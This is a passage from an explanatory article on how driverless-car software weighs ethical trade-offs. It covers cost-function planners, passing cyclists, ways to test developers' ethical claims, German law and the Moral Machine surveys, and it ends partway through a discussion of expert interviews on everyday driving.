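# Ethical judgments in the software of driverless cars: how they are specified, tested and audited after a crash

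## How a driverless car decides, and where ethics enters

A driverless car is one whose computers steer, accelerate and brake while nobody in it drives. Such cars already carry passengers in several cities. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's fleet alone has covered more than 200 million miles this way. A human driver settles most questions about other people's safety by habit, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. For a driverless car, engineers have to settle them beforehand, in software that every car in the fleet runs. Some engineers say that software can handle such questions ethically and with regard to context. Whether they are right depends first on how the car makes decisions.

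An automated driving system, as engineers use the term, is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, with no human driver on watch. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard behind much of the field's vocabulary, applies the term to levels 3 to 5 of driving automation. At lower levels, a human does part of the driving or supervises it.

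The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for these systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations grew out of a draft that requires manufacturers to describe this domain. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note on the draft by the law firm Sidley, lists what the description must include: geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other traffic the car will meet. The choice of domain removes some hard cases, because a system that its maker keeps off narrow country roads will never have to pass a cyclist on one.

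### One decision, from sensors to steering

Suppose the maker does allow such roads, and the car is on a two-way road with a solid double yellow line, which forbids crossing. It catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed, and an oncoming car is some way off. This situation is ordinary. *CARE Drive* (2026) uses a close variant from a real drive, in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist for a long time under the human supervision it requires. Overtaking accounts for a disproportionate share of cyclists' deaths and severe injuries, and 1,166 cyclists died in traffic crashes in the United States in 2023, according to *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026).

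*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical software as working in four stages. The first, perception, turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a set of objects with positions and speeds, and marks the area where the car can drive. Designers choose how much detail to keep at this stage. The robotaxi maker Zoox compresses the scene into a bird's-eye picture with about 60 layers of information, according to Amazon Science's undated account *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*. One layer might record whether a pedestrian is holding a phone. In a design like this, if perception doesn't record a child seat on the back of a bicycle, the later stages can't take it into account.

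The prediction software then estimates where each road user will go next. It assigns a probability to each of several possible paths, since a cyclist may ride straight or steer around a pothole. Zoox's software predicts about eight seconds ahead.

In the third stage, planning, software called the planner chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Many planners do this by sampling, a method that *Waypoints Matter* (2026) examines. They generate a batch of candidate trajectories, each a possible path and speed profile, and pick the one that best meets requirements of safety, comfort and what the vehicle can physically do. To compare the candidates, the planner uses a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a number, and chooses the trajectory with the lowest number. The cost function in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), for instance, adds up costs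 for safety, efficiency and comfort at each moment of the plan, then adds a cost for the state in which the plan ends.

These terms conflict, so each has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others. The safety term often represents risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. By that definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a grave injury is as great a risk as a one-in-ten chance of a bruise, if the injury's harm is rated at a hundred times the bruise's.

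The example below uses invented numbers to show how the weights affect the choice. Each candidate's score is the sum of its risks plus its delay in seconds times the delay weight. The chosen candidate, which has the lowest score, is in bold.

| Candidate trajectory | Risk to cyclist | Risk to people in cars | Delay (s) | Cost at delay weight 0.2 | Cost at delay weight 0.5 | Cost at 0.5, cyclist's risk left out |
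|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 1 | 10 | **4** | 7 | 6 |
| Pass close, inside the lane | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | **1** |
| Pass wide, over the line | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 | **6** | 4 |

The road, the cyclist and the oncoming car are the same in all three cost columns, and the car does something different in each. (A real planner would also need some treatment of the double yellow line, which rules out the wide pass unless someone has written in an exception.)

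Control, the last stage, converts the chosen trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. The car follows that trajectory only briefly before the whole cycle repeats, typically about ten times a second. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich replans after every time step. FrenetiX, another research planner, computes a new trajectory at every control cycle even when the old one would still work, according to *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Zoox updates its predictions every tenth of a second. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia, gives 100 milliseconds as the usual real-time limit and reports 99 milliseconds for the model.

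At that rate, an eight-second pass includes about eighty rounds of planning. If the oncoming car speeds up, a later round can cancel the pass. The decision to overtake may therefore be a series of small choices, each based on slightly different information, rather than one choice made at a single instant.

### Two ways to build the software

In the modular design described so far, the planner is a separate piece of software with a formula that an engineer can read. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write that this design gives each module a clear technical goal and makes failures relatively easy to interpret. They see a weakness in how the modules fit together. For instance, engineers may tune perception to score well on detecting objects in ways that do little for planning.

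The alternative is to train one neural network to go from sensor data to steering commands, or to a planned path. In the simplest version, the network learns by imitating recorded human driving, and nobody specifies a penalty for passing too close. Tesla switched to this approach after years with a modular system. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, gave as a reason that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Training a single network does not remove that difficulty. The network may not contain any one number for how a second of delay is weighed against a cyclist's margin, so someone who wants to know has to infer it from how the car behaves.

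Few current systems are pure examples of either design. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out, in the same Understanding AI article, that "end-to-end" describes how a network is trained, not whether it has parts. Guan and colleagues find that many influential end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate steps. Waymo's system mixes the two designs. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), engineers train it end to end, but it produces readable objects and road elements along the way, and a separate onboard layer verifies the main model's trajectories. Waymo says this layer checks them against physical constraints and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, defended this caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

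Such a check may settle less of an ethical question than it seems to, because a trajectory can respect the law and the laws of motion and still leave the cyclist with most of the risk. The modular design is also less transparent than its diagram suggests. The Munich planner has a readable cost function, but it relies on predictions from a neural network, so an engineer can look up the weight on the cyclist's risk and still be unable to say exactly why the system estimated that risk as it did.

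### Forced choices and everyday shares of risk

Public discussion of ethics in driverless cars usually starts from the trolley problem. Its best-known source is *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, an essay by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram, who can only choose which of two tracks it takes. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and anyone on the chosen track will die. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one. Yet most would be appalled by a judge who frames and executes an innocent man to stop rioters from killing five hostages, though the numbers are the same. Foot argued that the cases differ because the driver can only choose between injuring few and injuring many, while the judge would injure one person to help others, and the duty not to injure is in general stricter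 than the duty to help.

The driverless-car version of the trolley problem replaces the tracks with lanes. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* gives the example of a bicycle that suddenly enters the car's lane, so that the car must either hit it or swerve into oncoming traffic. Researchers have asked the public about such dilemmas in large surveys.

Foot herself noticed that the certainty was artificial. In real life, she wrote, it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the track would be killed, because he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel. A planner always works with probabilities. It also has many candidate trajectories rather than two, and it was already choosing a speed and a following distance before the emergency began. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects that a protected cycle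 lane would remove the choice between cyclist and oncoming car altogether. This is a good argument about street design, but it does not help engineers whose cars drive on roads without such a lane.

Forced choices can still happen, but software does not need a special routine to handle them. When no trajectory is free of collision, or every one exceeds the highest risk that the designers allow, the Geisslinger planner drops the terms for comfort and progress from the cost function it uses in ordinary driving and ranks the options by risk alone.

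Most of the ethical judgments lie in that daily calculation. While passing a cyclist, the car distributes risk through its speed, its distance and its position in the lane. Moving half a metre towards the centre reduces the risk to the cyclist but shifts some of it to the passengers and the people in the oncoming car. Slowing down lowers the risk for nearly everyone but makes the trip longer. Staying behind keeps the car on its own side of the line, but *CARE Drive* notes that a car following for minutes can make the cyclist uncomfortable. None of these options makes a death certain, and most of the time there is no crash.

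Elluswamy has called such moments "mini-trolley problems", in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. One of the examples is whether to drive around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. The phrase reflects how often these choices come up, but it blurs the difference between them and forced choices, where someone will be harmed and the question is who. Everyday choices are about how much risk each person should carry for someone else's convenience, and the car can usually wait.

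In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented 18 specialists from universities and industry with an everyday case. A car taking a passenger to an important meeting is behind a slow cyclist, on a road with a double yellow line and an empty opposite lane. The experts consistently put safety first. They were more flexible about the traffic rule, and they varied more in how they weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Suryana and colleagues also point out that a human driver settles each case as it comes, whereas a developer has to fix the trade-off for all the vehicles at once. A difference of a few centimetres in passing distance matters little to one cyclist on one day, but a fleet repeats it at every pass.

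A car therefore distributes risk whether or not anyone has given it an "ethics module". The Munich team ran three planners through 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. One aimed to distribute risk fairly, one minimised only the risk to the car itself, and a standard planner had no term for risk. The researchers compared the 100 highest risk values for the car, for everyone outside it, and for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body around them. Both planners that took risk into account lowered it for all three groups compared with the standard planner. The fair planner exposed vulnerable road users to substantially less risk than the planner that protected only the car, and raised the risk to the car's occupants only slightly. Vulnerable road users still carried more risk than the occupants did.

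The experiment supports the general point better than the exact sizes of the effects, because the simulated road users did not react to the car and the team used one example set of equal weights. In the crashes that occurred in the simulation, harm to people outside the car was similar for the fair and the selfish planner. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to inaccuracies in their risk model.

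A network trained on human driving has no risk term, but it still ends up with a distance at which it passes cyclists. If it learns only by imitation, that distance comes from the drivers in its training data. Elluswamy presents learning from human drivers as an advantage, because the cars "learn values that are aligned with what humans value". But *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method* reviews studies from several countries that fitted bicycles with ultrasonic sensors, and these consistently found that a substantial proportion of drivers pass closer than the recommended minimum. Unless the developer filters or corrects the recordings, the network learns from those close passes too.

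## What engineers claim, and how to turn each claim into something testable

When the Technical University of Munich announced its planner on 3 February 2023, Maximilian Geisslinger said that the algorithm "makes an ethical choice from among thousands of possible behaviors" (Technical University of Munich, *Autonomous driving*, 2023). This can mean that the software includes ethical considerations in its calculation, that its choices are ethically right, or that the software itself exercises ethical judgment. Anyone can check the first meaning by reading the code, which the university has published, but that would not settle the other two.

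Other developers' statements are ambiguous in the same way, so it helps to sort them into five levels. The table applies each level to a car passing a cyclist, with an example margin of 1.5 metres.

| Level of claim | Example | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Who can hold the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The car takes a factor into account | The planner considers the cyclist's risk | Changing only that risk changes the chosen trajectory | The trajectory stays the same however large the risk | The developer, or anyone if the code is open |
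| 2. The car follows a stated rule in tested cases | It left 1.5 m at every pass in the test | Results measured against a limit fixed beforehand | One tested pass below 1.5 m | The developer, or an outside tester with access |
| 3. The car follows the rule in new contexts | It leaves 1.5 m throughout its operational design domain | Many cases that the developer did not choose, and road records | One closer pass on the road | Outside testers, regulators, the operator |
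| 4. The rule is ethically right | 1.5 m is a fair margin | Reasons that withstand objections; no measurement is enough alone | A sound objection, such as that fast traffic calls for more room | Anyone who knows the rule and its effects |
| 5. The car itself judges or reasons | The car understands why the cyclist needs room | An agreed meaning of "understands", and proof that the reason produces the choice | The choice stays the same without the reason | The developer, or researchers with access to the model |

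### Claims about what the car does

Developers often claim that a car takes something into account. In the same statement, Geisslinger said that the algorithm "weighs various risks". *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) quotes a similar claim from David Margines, Waymo's director of product management. For small animals such as chipmunks and birds, Margines said, the company's AI "recognizes that braking or taking evasive action" can itself be dangerous. A tester can treat this as a claim about behavior rather than understanding, namely that the type of animal affects how the car brakes. The tester can then put a bird and then a deer in the same simulated lane, at the same distance, and compare the braking.

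Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy returned to the choice between a puddle and the oncoming lane in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a talk published in February 2026, now calling it a "tiny trolley problem" (Elluswamy, 2026). Elluswamy argued that the answer depends on both whether a car is coming and whether the Tesla can see far enough to know. Engineers can vary these two factors separately. For example, they can keep the puddle and the empty lane but add a parked van that blocks the view. If the car enters the lane just as readily, it is not taking visibility into account.

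A test like this shows that a factor affects the planner's behavior, but not that the effect is the right one. For example, a planner that passes closer to cyclists who wear helmets does take helmets into account. The developer has to state a rule for how the factor should change the planner's behavior.

Martin Kristensson, Volvo's head of product strategy, told Berk that the company's autonomous vehicles will "by design, drive calmly and comfortably, within set speed limits", which is close to a testable claim. The part about speed limits can be tested as it stands. To test "calmly", someone must give it a number, such as a maximum rate of braking in ordinary traffic, before seeing the results. The Munich announcement contains a stricter rule, that in unclear cases the car "always waits until the risk to all participants is acceptable". A single simulated run in which the car overtakes while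 the risk is above the acceptable level would refute it.

Mobileye, which supplies driving software to carmakers, has its own set of five rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind. Its chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, told Berk that in company simulations there were no accidents if every driver, human or automated, followed them. This claim covers only the cases simulated. Human drivers do not all follow the rules, so the result does not show how often a Mobileye car would crash among people who break them.

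Claims about new contexts need evidence from outside the developer's own test set. The Munich researchers said that algorithms like theirs can decide by their ethical principles in every possible traffic situation, but they had so far tested their own only in simulation and had yet to try it on the road with their research vehicle, EDGAR. The claim is trivially true in one sense, because a formula returns a number for any input. It is harder to show that the number still reflects the real risk on a road unlike any in the scenarios.

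Margines's account of how Waymo handles animals has the same gap. With large animals, Waymo gives priority to avoiding injury to people, and with small ones it takes the danger of braking into account. Berk asks what happens with a fox, or with an animal that might be a pet. A car can pass every test with deer and chipmunks and still respond to a fox in a way nobody intended. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* gives a general reason to expect such gaps. The car makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, so the right judgment may depend on context in ways that engineers can't know beforehand.

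Wayve, a British company that trains a single network to drive, claims that its software handles new places well. After the company arrived in San Francisco in late 2024, its AI soon learned to drive on the right instead of the left, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. This is evidence that the software can adapt, but every other car on the street visibly follows that convention. How much room to give a cyclist is less obvious from the traffic. To test whether a rule for passing cyclists carries over to a new city, Wayve could freeze the software version before the move and measure passing distances from the first day. Retraining the network on local driving first would defeat the purpose of the test, because the streets would no longer be new to it.

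No number of passed tests can fully confirm a claim about how a car behaves in all contexts, because a single failure would refute it. People outside the developer may also know of such a failure. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has a report that on 26 August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn and crossed partly into the opposing lane. That event would refute a claim that these cars always stay on their own side of the road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* describes the recall, which covers driving software from before 19 December 2025.

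### Claims that the rule is right

A car can follow a rule perfectly even if the rule is bad. At the Paris motor show in 2016, a Mercedes manager named von Hugo gave a rule for crashes in which the car can save only some people: "Save the one in the car". According to Fortune (2016), the reasoning was that a crash is too chaotic to know what will happen next to people outside the car, so the car should save those it knows it can save. Testers could check fairly easily whether a car follows this rule, but many people would still reject the rule.

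Mercedes-Benz soon told reporters that the interview had misquoted von Hugo. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* printed the official position of Daimler, then the parent company, that neither programmers nor automated systems are "entitled to weigh the value of human ...". This is an ethical claim too, but testers can check part of it. If they replace one simulated pedestrian with another of a different age, and the physical risk stays the same, the car should do the same thing. People can still argue about whether Daimler is right to forbid the weighing. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Responsibility for technological progress*, an engineer in the company's legal department, Christoph Höhmann, works on such questions.

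In a post that followed the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy said that cars trained on human data learn values "aligned with what humans value". This combines the claim that the network drives as people do with the claim that people drive as they ought to. Tesla could test the first claim by comparing its cars with human drivers on the same roads, but no measurement of the network can show that the second is true.

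Shalev-Shwartz told Berk that Mobileye can tune its cars to local driving anywhere, but "just because we can do it, doesn't mean that we should", and that regulators ought to decide whether they like how people drive in their city. In a talk covered by Yeshiva University, a Mobileye speaker named Navon said "we're not moral ethicists but computer scientists". Navon thought that only government could be impartial, since coders, suppliers, carmakers and owners all have conflicts of interest.

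Shalev-Shwartz's best-known remark, made to Berk, is that the trade-off between safety and speed "really affects 99% of the moral questions around autonomous vehicles". It is harder to classify because it describes the subject rather than any car, and the figure is best read as emphasis. It becomes a claim at level 4 if a developer infers that balancing safety and speed well takes care of nearly all the ethics. That does not follow, because a close pass and a wide pass of the cyclist can take equally long and differ only in who bears the risk. Shalev-Shwartz also argued in the same article that cars should treat each other equally whoever owns them, which is a question of fairness between people that no speed setting can resolve.

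In Stony Brook University's *Programming Morality*, Wolf Schäfer, who leads an automotive ethics group there, separates "moral" machines, which follow certain ethical rules, from "rightful" ones, which society has certified for public roads. This distinction offers a way to proceed without agreement on what is right. Certification is a matter of record, so a developer who can't prove that a rule is right may still be able to prove that someone with the authority to approve it has done so.

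### Claims that the car judges

Nvidia makes the boldest claims about judgment. On 5 January 2026 it presented Alpamayo, a family of open driving models, and promised vehicles that "perceive, reason and act with humanlike judgment" (NVIDIA, 2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Alpamayo "the world's first thinking, reasoning autonomous vehicle AI", as Axios reported in *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). He added that it "reasons about what action it is about to take", according to The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026).

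Nvidia's own announcement narrows these claims. Developers are meant to use the Alpamayo models as teachers for smaller models, not run them directly in the car. Developers would have to show separately that a smaller model reasons as its teacher does. The legal notice lists Alpamayo's "bringing reasoning to autonomous vehicles" among the forward-looking statements, and the company warns that actual results may differ from these.

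Alpamayo 1 produces a reasoning trace, a written explanation that testers can examine, alongside each planned path. If the trace gives the cyclist as the reason for slowing down, a tester can remove the cyclist and see whether the car still slows. The tester can also alter the trace and see whether the path changes. If neither change affects the car's behaviour, the stated reason did not produce the choice. If both do, the reason plays a real part in the decision, though people may still disagree about whether to call that judgment. Tesla's approach may leave less to examine on the road. Elluswamy said that engineers can attach reasoning during training and detach it afterwards, since "the reasoning can be implicit".

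Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, says on the website of its investor SoftBank that Wayve's AI reads text to learn about concepts including "risk and human values", as well as broader subjects such as science and ethics. He says this lets it understand concepts far beyond its training data. The claim about understanding is at level 5. The claim about reading only describes the training and does not by itself reach even level 1, because a network can train on a text about protecting cyclists without changing how the car passes them.

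Good behaviour does not prove that a car is reasoning ethically. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated emergencies to follow a rule they drew from Kant's ethics. The rule required staying on course in all 200 scenarios, and the network learned to do so reliably. They point out that a program that ignored the scene and always stayed on course would have scored just as well, so they do not count the result as evidence of Kantian reasoning. By the same argument, a perfect score does not show that a car took the relevant factors into account unless the test includes cases where the right action differs.

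### Companies that claim only safety

Waymo and Zoox, which both run robotaxis, mostly avoid the word "ethical". Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified to a US Senate committee on 4 February 2026. He reported in *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) that Waymo's cars had one-fifth as many injury-causing crashes as human drivers over the same mileage, and one-twelfth as many injury-causing crashes involving a pedestrian. He used the word "moral" only for the company's duty to invest in road safety. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, described its aim similarly in a conversation at Stanford's business school, saying "We want to be the world's most trusted driver" (McDowell, 2026).

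Such figures are easier to check than most claims about ethics because outsiders can compare them with crash reports. They also give some idea of how the benefits are distributed, since the reduction was larger for crashes involving pedestrians than for injury crashes in general. But outsiders can't tell from the figures what rule produced that result, or whether anyone intended it.

Both companies also rely on a safety case, which Peña defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "adequately safe" for a given use. Zoox published its framework in August 2026, and Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) compares the result to showing one's work on a maths problem. Zoox (2026) describes safety as a property of the whole system, and its engineers begin by listing hazards. The list can include passing a cyclist too closely, but someone still has to set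 the minimum passing distance.

"Adequately" therefore involves an ethical judgment. At Waymo, a board of three executives makes the final decision to deploy, after teams have tested the system against internal criteria. The certification firm TÜV SÜD has audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it follows industry standards for safety cases. The audit is independent evidence of how Waymo builds its argument, but it does not establish that the accepted level of risk is fair to people outside the car.

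### Whether forced choices arise

Developers also disagree about whether a driverless car will ever have to choose whom to hit. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports that David Twohig, an engineer who has worked for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth. The French motoring site paraphrases him as saying that a driverless car could in theory never face a crash it can't prevent, but questions the claim by adding "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

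Taken literally, this claim covers every context, so one crash is enough to refute it. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes such a crash. A pedestrian stepped into the road from behind a tall SUV, directly into the path of a Waymo car. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph but still hit the pedestrian. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph, so the car may well have done better than a person. Waymo evidently expects worse crashes, since Streetsblog USA reports that the company has a plan for when one of its cars kills someone.

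A more defensible version of Twohig's view is that forced choices are too rare to deserve so much attention. A forced choice arises only when it is too late to brake but steering still works, every path would hit someone, and the software detects all this in time. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) notes that the trolley problem deliberately sets aside questions such as whether the trolley could stop. Evans (2025), in *A Brief History of Automated Vehicle Ethics*, told an industry symposium to "stop talking about the trolley problem", arguing that the ethics of these vehicles isn't just about critical scenarios.

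Mbrice and colleagues take the opposite view, that every junction where a collision is imminent "is, in some form, a trolley problem". Waymo's crash also counts against this view. The collision was imminent, but in Waymo's account the car braked hard and there was no second person it might have hit instead. Schäfer makes the more modest claim that engineers can't rule out dilemmas and so must prepare for them.

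A better reason to prepare, given by Stanford HAI, is that a car facing an unavoidable collision will do something, whether or not anyone planned it. This holds even if manufacturers, as they reply, program cars to be safe and not to solve trolley problems. Preparation becomes more pressing as fleets grow and drive more miles. If a forced choice came up once in 100 million miles (an invented figure), a fleet that had driven 200 million would have faced about two. The true rate would have to come from the companies' decision logs, which record what each car perceived, predicted, compared and chose. Testers can more easily find out how the car behaves, because they can stage a forced choice in simulation however rare it is on the road.

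Many of the decisions that matter are made before a collision is imminent. The World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018) discusses what speed is safe enough when walking pace is too slow to get anyone anywhere. Waymo's car was travelling at about 17 mph when the pedestrian appeared. Passing the SUV more slowly might have avoided the collision, but a rule requiring this would slow every trip on streets lined with parked cars.

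## Choosing the values the car should follow

Whether Waymo's car should have passed that SUV more slowly is a question about values, and software can only apply an answer that somebody has already chosen. Engineers can draw on answers from legislators, expert commissions, the general public and specialists in everyday driving, though these groups have often answered different questions.

### What German law settles

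Germany was the first country to regulate driverless cars comprehensively, according to Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. Its parliament did so in 2021 by adding new sections to the Road Traffic Act. The official text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), includes amendments up to May 2026. Section 1e requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

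- (a) It aims to avoid and reduce damage.
- (b) If it cannot avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account, and human life has the highest priority.
- (c) If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

Condition (b) settles simple cases, such as whether to hit a parked car to spare a pedestrian. It is less clear on whether to accept a one-in-a-million risk to someone's life to avoid the certain loss of a lorry full of goods, because "highest priority" doesn't specify how much property loss would justify a given risk to life.

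Condition (c) covers more situations than English versions suggest. Kirchmair's translation has "harm" to human life and the Library of Congress (2021) summary has "injury", but the German word, *Gefährdung*, means endangerment. The condition can therefore apply while everyone still has a good chance of escaping unhurt. The Library of Congress also gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. These examples come from the government's explanatory memorandum, which the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, printed with the bill; they are not in the act itself. The memorandum introduces them with *etwa* ("such as"), so other characteristics may count too.

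The drafters kept the rule general because they thought that regulating individual dilemmas in advance would leave gaps, so they set only a framework for programmers. Britain uses an even broader standard, that of a careful and competent human driver.

Section 1e also bears on the car stuck behind the cyclist, because it requires the car to obey traffic law by itself. If the car could continue only by breaking a rule, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may approve it. The memorandum discusses a stationary obstacle on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. But a car behind a moving cyclist can continue lawfully, so on a literal reading it stays there.

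The manufacturer must make a binding declaration to the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and in the operating manual, that the car meets the conditions. According to the memorandum, this declaration would be enough for a transitional period wherever the authority could not yet test a requirement.

### What the expert commissions left open

Parliament took most of the ethical rules in section 1e from the 2017 report of a commission that the transport minister had appointed in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, and its members included lawyers and philosophers. Kirchmair traces conditions (a) and (b) to the commission's rules 2 and 7, and condition (c) to the opening of rule 9.

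The act omits the rest of rule 9, which concerns the hardest question, whether a car may harm one person to save several. The rule forbids "offsetting" victims against one another. The commission added that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who have no part in it.

The members could not agree on how these statements fit together. One argument was based on a 2006 Constitutional Court ruling on hijacked aircraft that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would treat them as instruments. The opposing argument was that programmers do not know who the victims will be, and that software which lowers the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the people it later harms. The commission refused to conclude that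 a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but it thought that minimising the number of victims might be permissible when all of them were already in imminent danger. It said that its discussion was unfinished.

The act gives developers in Germany no instruction on whether a car should consider the number of people it could harm. The commission's rule 8 partly explains the reluctance. A court can later find that a driver who killed one person to save several acted unlawfully but was not culpable. Such a verdict depends on the circumstances, so programmers cannot easily turn it into an instruction for future cases.

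A 2022 decree filled one gap by setting a rule for when a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's. The car must not give those people's protection lower priority than that of its occupants. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it responded to the Mercedes manager's remark about saving the person in the car. The rule doesn't forbid the reverse, so a car that protected cyclists more than its own passengers would comply.

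A European Commission expert group took another approach in 2020. One of its 20 recommendations is to handle crash dilemmas by distributing risk and following shared ethical principles. This suits a planner better than a list of whom to save, since a planner already compares risks. But someone still has to identify the shared principles and decide what distribution is fair. Suryana and colleagues object that the recommendations on dilemmas assume an unavoidable crash and so leave most everyday conflicts without guidance.

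### What the Moral Machine can and cannot supply

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment whose results appeared in 2018, members of the public chose which of two groups a self-driving car should harm when it had to harm one or the other. The groups differed in size and membership, with some scenarios setting children against older people, or doctors against homeless people. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, the experiment collected 40 million responses in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories.

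Respondents strongly preferred to save the larger group. Their preference for saving the young was the third strongest worldwide, and their preference for sparing people who obeyed the traffic rules was about as prominent. Countries fell into three clusters (Western, Eastern and Southern) with different patterns of answers. Too few people in African countries took part for a cluster to emerge there.

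The design forced people to discriminate, which is a serious problem if their answers are to be used as a specification. Bigman and Gray ran a much smaller study, with fewer than 1,000 participants, in which people could also choose to treat both sides equally. Hölzer reports that, with this option, the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% chose equal treatment on age. However, 53.1% still preferred to save people who obey the rules.

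The same study's finding about numbers is disputed. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, report that 81.6% still wanted to save as many lives as possible and only 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary material and concluded that the two figures appear to be reversed. A reversal would matter because Paulo and Kirchmair suggest that the public's preference for saving the many may be their book's most important finding. A developer should check which figures are correct before citing the study for either rule.

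Even a secure majority for saving the greater number would not amount to a rule, because people's judgments also depend on how the lives are saved. In another study that Hölzer cites, about 90% of people accepted diverting a trolley from five people towards one, but only about 10% accepted pushing a man off a bridge to stop it, although the number of lives is the same in both cases. Kirchmair points out that this difference is what first puzzled Foot and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A survey that varies only the size of the groups cannot measure it.

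Some of the Moral Machine's questions were never meant to become rules in a car's software. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the psychologists who created the experiment, has explained that the team included social status to show the limits of using such experiments for policy. In any case, current cars cannot reliably detect a pedestrian's age, sex or social status, and Hölzer adds that they cannot always tell how many people are there.

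*According to Whose Morals?* (2025) argues that nobody can translate moral preferences into a formal specification, because these preferences differ between cultures and depend on context. Disagreement between cultures makes it hard to choose a rule, but it does not stop anyone from coding the rule once it is chosen. A rule such as "ignore social status" is easier to code than most traffic law. The point about context is stronger, since a rigid rule may give the wrong result in a case that nobody foresaw.

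Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, reject part of the criticism and defend the data as a real contribution to the debate on regulation. That seems fair as long as regulators use the survey to learn which rules the public would find hard to accept, since it can't establish which rule is right for an engineer to adopt.

### Studies of ordinary driving

None of this helps much with everyday driving, such as following a cyclist. The interviews by Suryana and colleagues are more useful there. Of the 35 specialists they invited, 18 took part, twelve from universities and six from industry, in the Netherlands, the United States, Britain and Israel. The participants first explained in their own words what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and which moral aspects matter. They then watched a video of the cyclist case and discussed the reasons behind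 each road user's next move.

The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons on four levels. Normative reasons concern values such as fairness and avoiding harm. Strategic reasons concern the goals of the trip, such as arriving on time. Tactical reasons concern dealings with other road users, such as when to overtake or give way, and operational reasons concern braking and steering. The researchers were guided by the idea, taken from work on "meaningful human control", that the car's behaviour should respond to the human reasons that justify an action.

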